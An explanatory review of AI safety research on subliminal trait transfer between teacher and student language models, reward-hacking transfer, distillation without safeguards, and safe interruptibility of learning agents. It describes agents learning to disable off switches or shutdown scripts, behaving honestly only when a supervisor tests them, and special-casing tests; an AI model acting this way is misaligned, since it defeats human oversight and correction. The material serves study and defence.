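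Experiments do not need such assumptions, because if doctors assign treatment at random, severity no longer affects who receives it. With about 110 patients in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 77.5% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. However, about 19 more patients would die in the untreated group than in the treated one. Doctors can justify such a trial only if they are uncertain which option is better, and a program that experiments freely on patients would be unacceptable.

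Random assignment also doesn't give the learner the doctors' knowledge. Suppose the treatment had serious side effects, so that only 80% of mild patients survived with it instead of 95%. A learner that couldn't see severity would do best by treating everyone, and 70% of patients would survive. The doctors would still treat mostly the severe patients, and 73% would survive.

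## Can a student pick up traits that are not visible in the teacher's data?

A student language model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the training data appear to contain nothing about it. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Developers usually check training data by reading or filtering them, so they could miss a trait passed on this way.

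### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher is a language model that is told it loves owls in its system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply that refers to the trait and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names owls more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with computer code and written reasoning, and with *misaligned* teachers, which give harmful or deceptive answers.

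In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) added a control that changes how to interpret such results. They trained some students on 100,000 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, and others on lists from a teacher told to hate them. The original model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of its answers, compared with 42% for students of the cat-loving teacher and 39% for students of the cat-hating teacher. These students had mostly picked up the topic rather than the attitude. The attitude mattered more for other traits. Students named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers when the teacher was told to love it and 3% when the teacher was told to hate it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

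Amjith and colleagues also found the effect in image generation. When they used a student of a cat-preferring teacher to process the prompts for an image generator, the share of cats among pictures of "my favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. Students of teachers that preferred particular colours or art styles hardly changed the pictures.

A student may also shift towards a trait related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured the effect of each teacher trait on many student answers and found that a related answer sometimes gained more than the teacher's own. A test that checks only for the teacher's favourite colour could therefore miss a change in the student's preferences among similar colours.

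### Why a shared starting point helps

Subliminal learning is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0. The strength of a trait is w₁ + w₂, and the network's output on an unrelated task is 2w₁ − w₂. One training step to strengthen the trait raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1. The trait's strength in the teacher is now 0.2, and the teacher's output on the unrelated task has risen from 0 to 0.1.

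The student starts with the same weights and trains only to match the unrelated output. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.1 × (2, −1) = (0.02, −0.01). The student's trait rises from 0 to 0.01, although nothing in its training measured the trait.

In general, the change in the student's trait is

teacher's step × student's step × (t · u)²

where t lists how much each weight affects the trait, u lists how much each weight affects the unrelated output, and t · u is the sum of the products of matching entries. This product appears twice, because the teacher's training on the trait changes the unrelated output, and the student's training on that output then changes the trait. Since a square can't be negative, the student can't move away from the trait. If the student started from different weights, the formula would multiply two different products, and the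 result could be positive or negative.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the same result for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains only on the digits, but this also changes its ghost outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same earlier layers. The student learns to match the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise. It sees no digits or labels during training, yet it recognises digits much better than chance.

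The theorem covers one small training step, and the effect it guarantees may be tiny or zero. Real training takes many steps, and Li and colleagues point out that the square no longer holds exactly as the weights drift, although they argue that a part with the same form remains. When a teacher's trait comes from a system prompt, no training step produced it, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment.

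The theorem also doesn't identify which parts of a network carry the trait. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, investigated this in a digit network. Transfer failed when they froze the student's first set of weights, but still occurred when they froze the last set. The student's accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the similarity between its internal representations and the teacher's.

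### Learning the teacher's internal direction

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

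Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector by taking the teacher's average activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" and subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt. Fine-tuning changed the student's activations in much the same direction as this vector. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

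They also removed the vector from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, leaving the system prompt in place, and the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added the vector to a model with no such prompt, a student trained on that model's numbers did acquire the trait. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The vector therefore explains much of the transfer, but not all of it.

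This account explains how training on numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding the vector for cats makes a model more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it chooses. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the altered numbers. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it favour cats. In a different base model, the vector for cats would affect numbers differently, so a student built on that model would not learn the vector from the altered numbers.

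The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't make the model prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference from their teachers either.

### Can a filter find the trait?

Banning the numbers or symbols that the teacher overuses is an obvious defence, but it can lead the teacher to overuse others. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested such bans with 16 traits, six formats and two models. A teacher told to love slugs wrote 8 slightly too often as the second digit of its numbers. When they banned 8 in that position, it wrote 3 too often as the third digit, and when they banned that too, it wrote 8 too often as the third digit. A new excess appeared after a ban in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, and never with neutral prompts.

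Stricter bans made the trait visible. When all digits were banned, a teacher told to love snails sometimes wrote "snail" in its lists. When that word was banned, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when the word's first three letters were banned, it wrote strings such as "snill".

Bans still reduced what students learned. The widest ban cut transfer to a quarter of its original level, although the difference in character frequencies between two teachers with different traits stayed at 81% of its original size. Visible differences in the text are therefore a poor measure of how much a student will acquire. Kim and Choi also changed the small group of components inside the teacher that introduced the trait into its output, which halved transfer. Changing the same number of randomly chosen components had no detectable effect.

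Another approach is to work out the teacher's prompt from the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) proves that, with unlimited unfiltered data, no other prompt predicts the teacher's replies as well as its actual one. The paper's method searches for a prompt that makes the observed numbers most probable. For datasets from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 prompts it found named the right animal. Developers could use such a search to check data before training, but the search needs a model similar enough to the teacher to interpret the numbers.

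### What comes from the teacher and what from the data

In ordinary fine-tuning, the teacher writes the text and determines what the student should imitate, so the two influences are hard to separate. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues separated them in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) by using distillation, in which one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities that the student learns to match.

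The teachers were trained to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The students, which started from the same original model, then learned from these teachers on harmless requests. For fine-tuning and off-policy distillation, the teachers wrote the answers, and another model removed any that looked harmful. In on-policy distillation, the teachers scored only the tokens that the students had chosen.

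The table shows how often, in per cent, students of Llama-3.1-8B teachers later gave coherent but harmful answers. The original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | Trained on varied everyday requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

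On everyday requests, both kinds of distillation passed on more of the harmful behaviour than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning trains the student only on the tokens the teacher chose, while off-policy distillation trains it on the teacher's probabilities for all the alternatives. On-policy distillation gives less information about each token, but the teacher scores the student's own text.

The on-policy result is more surprising because the student never trains on text the teacher wrote. To check that training wasn't just reinforcing the student's own occasional harmful answers, Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each update. This discarded 15% to 20% of the text and made no difference to the final rate. The theorem may explain this, because its argument doesn't depend on who wrote the text. If the teacher's probabilities for harmless words differ slightly from the student's, training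 the student to match them can change weights that also affect harmful answers.

The results with everyday answers are weaker evidence of hidden transfer than the experiments with numbers, because the filter may have missed subtly bad advice in a few answers. The mathematics results are harder to explain this way. The harmful rate was 21.8%, about three times the original model's, even when off-policy distillation used the correct answers that came with the problems and the teacher wrote nothing.

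In another test, Askin and colleagues used one Qwen teacher that gave harmful answers when tutoring people about medicine and another that did so when summarising sports texts. They trained students of each teacher on that teacher's own text and on the other teacher's text. Students of the medical teacher gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time after training on its own text and 51.7% after training on the sports teacher's text. Students of the sports teacher did so 16.4% of the time after training on its own text and 12.8% after training on the medical teacher's. Each student's harmful answers also appeared in the areas typical of its teacher, whichever teacher had written the text. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer and the data determine how much transfers. Training on mathematics problems transferred much less than training on everyday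 requests, even with more than six times as many examples.

An aligned teacher can repair a student in the same way. Askin and colleagues took students trained to give harmful answers and retrained them with an aligned teacher. All three training methods brought the rate of harmful answers close to the original model's. Distillation worked even on the harmful text that had corrupted the students, because the teacher gave that text low probability. Repair was more complete than corruption, perhaps because the models had extensive safety training before the researchers made them harmful. An aligned teacher might do less for a student without such training.

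### How fragile is the effect?

Many of these results depend on how the student trains. Most of the experiments use *low-rank* fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the trait did not transfer in any of the three models they tested.

The update rule also affected whether the student picked up the trait. Plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight, but the trait transferred only with Adam. Blank and colleagues traced this to a few weights with very large gradients, which hide the trait's weak signal unless the method scales them down. Other researchers reported that plain gradient descent can also transfer the trait if carefully tuned, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this. They also found a much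 weaker effect in Google's Gemma model than in Alibaba's Qwen, and less clear results when they trained Qwen for ten passes through the data instead of two.

Results can vary even between students of the same teacher. Amjith and colleagues asked three students of the cat-hating teacher which animal they hated. One named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two did so in less than 1%.

But data can carry the teacher's trait even when the student doesn't acquire it. Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from datasets that had no effect on the student. Some models that had shown no subliminal learning then acquired the trait when the researchers added tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the weights that represent individual tokens.

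The teacher and student also do not always need to share a base model. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. To encourage flattery or misalignment, they also selected examples from a real dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and the effects carried over to other models. All models can learn from the meaning of ordinary text, whereas a list of numbers depends more on the peculiarities of one model.

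The risk is therefore greatest when a developer distils one of its models into another with the same base, which is common. Someone who trains a different base model on narrow data, such as mathematics solutions, has less reason to worry about hidden traits.

### Correct answers with the wrong reasoning

Filtering can also fail when the problem is visible in the text. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could solve the task properly and fail that test, or cheat by adding a special case to pass it.

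The researchers generated the training data with a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the data by hand. They then fine-tuned the same model on the 146 remaining examples, without that system prompt.

Although every answer in its training data was honest, the trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When Azarbal and colleagues left the prompt in place during training, cheating fell.

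The likely reason is that the examples included the model's reasoning as well as its final programs, and the filter checked only the programs. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three integers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a special case to get around it, and then wrote a correct program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts and stated an intention to pass them in 32%. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token, including the reasoning, so it taught the model to think about passing the tests even when no prompt asked it to.

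This differs from subliminal learning because anyone could read the suspicious reasoning in the examples. Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before training, but remained higher than when the prompt was left in during training. Since the effect appeared across models, hidden traces specific to GPT-4o-mini can't fully explain it.

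The evidence comes from one small dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Readers of the post suggested testing the explanation by training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. Removing the prompt was also unusual, and the researchers don't think the experiment explains why commercial models cheat. But it shows that selecting demonstrations by their results can reinforce the reasoning patterns that preceded those results.

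### Ability without safeguards

A student can also fail to pick up a desirable trait. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and some have warned that competitors can copy a model's abilities without these refusals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company argued that models built this way are unlikely to retain the original models' safeguards. In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory. The same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' normally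 hidden reasoning.

Anthropic gave no measurements of how distilled models respond to dangerous requests, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. But its claim is plausible because, according to Anthropic, the campaigns concentrated on reasoning, programming and using software tools. If a competitor sends a model three million programming questions, the model is unlikely to refuse any of them. The resulting data show how it writes programs, but not which requests it would refuse. They have a gap in coverage, like the log of a robot operator who never recharged on a low battery.

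In experiments by Askin and colleagues, harmless text restored caution in students that shared a base model with the teacher and had already had safety training. A competitor's model usually has a different base, so it is less likely to acquire the teacher's caution from answers about programming. To copy the teacher's refusals, the competitor would have to include dangerous requests among its questions and train on the responses. It could also give the student its own safety training.

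## What does an off-policy learner learn from human interruptions?

People also shape a learner's data when they stop it or take control of it. An interruption changes the behaviour policy because the person chooses some of the recorded actions. The learner may then learn about its supervisor as well as its task. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people interrupt it, or to disable the button they use to interrupt it.

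### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect that fetching boxes is more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing.

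If the robot counts the shutdowns as part of its task, fetching boxes earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay inside. The owner only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but the robot has learned from the shutdowns to stop doing its more important job.

A *safely interruptible* learner still learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. It has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. In off-policy terms, the behaviour policy is the learner's own policy with human interruptions mixed in, and the target policy is the best policy without them.

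### The term that makes the difference

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When the person presses the button, the robot shuts down as if it had chosen to, and the log records "shut down" as its action.

Suppose each trip has two steps. Going outside earns 0. The robot then either carries a box in, which earns 1, or shuts down, which earns 0, and the trip ends. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values the first step by the best next action, and Sarsa by the action that actually came next:

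Q-learning: 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 0) = 0.9

Sarsa: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45

Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside. The Q-learning robot also learns that shutting down earns nothing, but this doesn't affect its estimate of the value of going outside, because carrying a box is the better action there. Sarsa's estimate is correct for a robot that people will keep interrupting.

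A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The update draws the next action from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed. Once the robot stops exploring at random, the drawn action is always to carry a box, and the value of going outside rises to 0.9.

### What the guarantee requires

The log must record the action the robot actually carried out. If it lists "carry a box" even when a person shut the robot down, carrying a box will seem to earn only 0.5, and Q-learning will also value going outside at 0.45.

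*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a simulated warehouse. To reach its goal, a program had to cross a square where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disabled the interruptions. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an improved form of deep Q-learning, did not. But Rainbow's result depended on a code change that made it learn from the action the interruption had imposed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed.

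An informal experiment by Richard Möhn didn't meet this condition. A program had to balance a pole on a cart, and the episode ended whenever the cart moved too far right. With these interruptions, the cart's average position was further left for both Q-learning and a version of Sarsa. Möhn drew no firm conclusion from the difference, and the guarantee doesn't cover interruptions that end the episode.

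The learner must also keep trying every action in every state, as Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof requires. If a person shut the robot down every time it went outside, the robot would never find out that carrying a box earns 1. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore some interruptions, especially early on. In one of their schedules, the robot obeys the button with probability 1 − 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. When it isn't obeying the button, it acts at random with probability 1/√n. The probability that it takes a random action without being overridden is at least 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the robot never stops exploring.

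This is a serious drawback for an emergency button, because the robot would still have a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit to a state. The schedule allows for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use similar schedules and expect faster ones to work in practice.

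Deleting the interrupted episodes from the log can introduce a new bias. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. One option is worth 1/2. Another is worth 1/3 on average, because it sometimes leads to a good state worth 2/3 and sometimes to a worse one. If people interrupt every episode that reaches the worse state, and the developer deletes those episodes, the second option appears to be worth 2/3. The learner will then choose it, and people will have to interrupt more often.

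### How other algorithms respond

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on whether the values or rewards it maximises take the interruptions into account. Leike and colleagues had explained their results by the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. That difference isn't the deciding factor, because the modified version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

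The analysis covers anything that replaces the action a policy chose, including safety constraints and damaged motors. In one experiment, a program chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it got the other option. It could do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before the program could act in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the program received a reward of −3.

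The table shows what each algorithm learned in all 100 training runs and the average reward that follows from these rules. Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
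| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An honest program would have earned a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving honestly only in the simulation, where the supervisor checked. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for later interventions but not for one that replaces its current action, so it avoided the supervised task without disguising its behaviour. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

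A learner that ignores changes to its actions can also do harm. In another task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a program can earn a reward of 5 by drinking whisky on its way to a goal worth 50, but it then moves at random most of the time. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it calculates values as if it will choose every later action itself. In Langlois and Everitt's simplified versions of the two tasks, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite.

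A developer can sometimes get both tasks right by choosing which action to record. For an interruption, the log should contain the action the person imposed. For the whisky, it should contain the action the program chose, so that the stumbling counts as a consequence of being drunk. Recording the chosen action works only if the change to it depends on what the policy would do in the current state. The supervisor's test in the simulation fails this condition because it depends on what the policy would do in another state.

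### Learning from other agents' interruptions

Making each learner safely interruptible on its own may not be enough when several learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Both cars earn rewards for speed and lose rewards for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still take control, but he can't safely brake if there is snow on the road.

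If each car observes both cars' actions and learns a value for every combination, Q-learning's updates don't depend on the interruptions. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cars. If each car learns values only for its own actions, the other driver's interventions become part of its environment and can affect its Q-learning updates.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every learner when any of them is interrupted, and leaving those steps out of training. This avoids the bias that deleting whole episodes would cause because, in their model, the decision to interrupt comes before the step's outcome. The remaining steps therefore still show what each action leads to when nobody interrupts. But interruptions can affect which of several stable patterns of behaviour the group settles into.

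### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to a learner that stores its values in a table and has unlimited experience, so the robot may still behave badly after a week in the warehouse. El Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that neural networks may overfit to the states that interruptions push the learner into.

Orseau and Armstrong extend a weaker form of the guarantee to an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. But nobody could build this planner, and it chooses its actions as if it will never be interrupted. The result doesn't cover a program that predicts when people will stop it and plans accordingly.

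The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, describes interruptibility as one part of *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to help people correct it. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to disable its off switch or to protect it. *Human Control* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a system must follow a person's instructions and not improperly influence their decision to stop it.

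Ignoring interruptions also wastes information. The warehouse owner shuts the robot down because rain could damage it, a risk the reward doesn't include. A Q-learning robot will go out in every storm, and someone will have to rescue it. It learns what happens after a shutdown, but learns nothing from the person's decision to shut it down. By contrast, robots trained on human corrections with DAgger or RECAP treat the person's choice as correct.

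*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how a robot could instead use an interruption as evidence about what people want. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −1. Acting immediately is worth 0.4 on average. If the robot waits and the owner stops only bad plans, the average rises to 0.7, so the robot benefits from leaving its off switch working.

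This reasoning depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car shouldn't give a toddler passenger an off switch. A robot that is certain of its aims also gains nothing by waiting. Q-learning's indifference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the reward or on a sensible supervisor, but it can't correct a wrong reward.

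### Does this apply to language models?

The guarantee for Q-learning doesn't carry over to the *policy-gradient* methods, such as GRPO, that developers mostly use to train language models. These methods directly make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A2C, which learned to disable its off switch, is also a policy-gradient method. Leike and colleagues describe such methods as not safely interruptible by default, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

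GRPO could reward a model for avoiding interruptions. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and every attempt succeeds unless a shutdown script stops it. Two attempts disable the script and succeed. Of the remaining six, three succeed and the script stops the other three, which get a reward of 0. Each success then has an advantage of 0.77 and each failure −1.29. The six attempts that left the script alone have an average advantage of −0.26, so training favours disabling it.

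Leaving the stopped attempts out of training would remove this incentive, since all the remaining attempts succeeded. But it could bring back the bias from deleted episodes. If people stop a risky approach whenever it starts to go wrong, the model will learn only from the times the approach went well.

The incentive in this example arises only if interruptions happen during training and lower the reward. Tests of finished models don't show whether that happened. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models found out, partway through a series of questions, that requesting the next one would run a script to shut them down. Some models still managed to keep answering questions. But the paper argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

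Developers can also protect the off switch without relying on what a model has learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning loop and that the agent can't tamper with. Such a mechanism would prevent a model from disabling the script in the programming example, but it wouldn't prevent a model from avoiding an intervention by behaving well during the supervisor's test, as the program trained with evolution strategies did in Langlois and Everitt's experiment.
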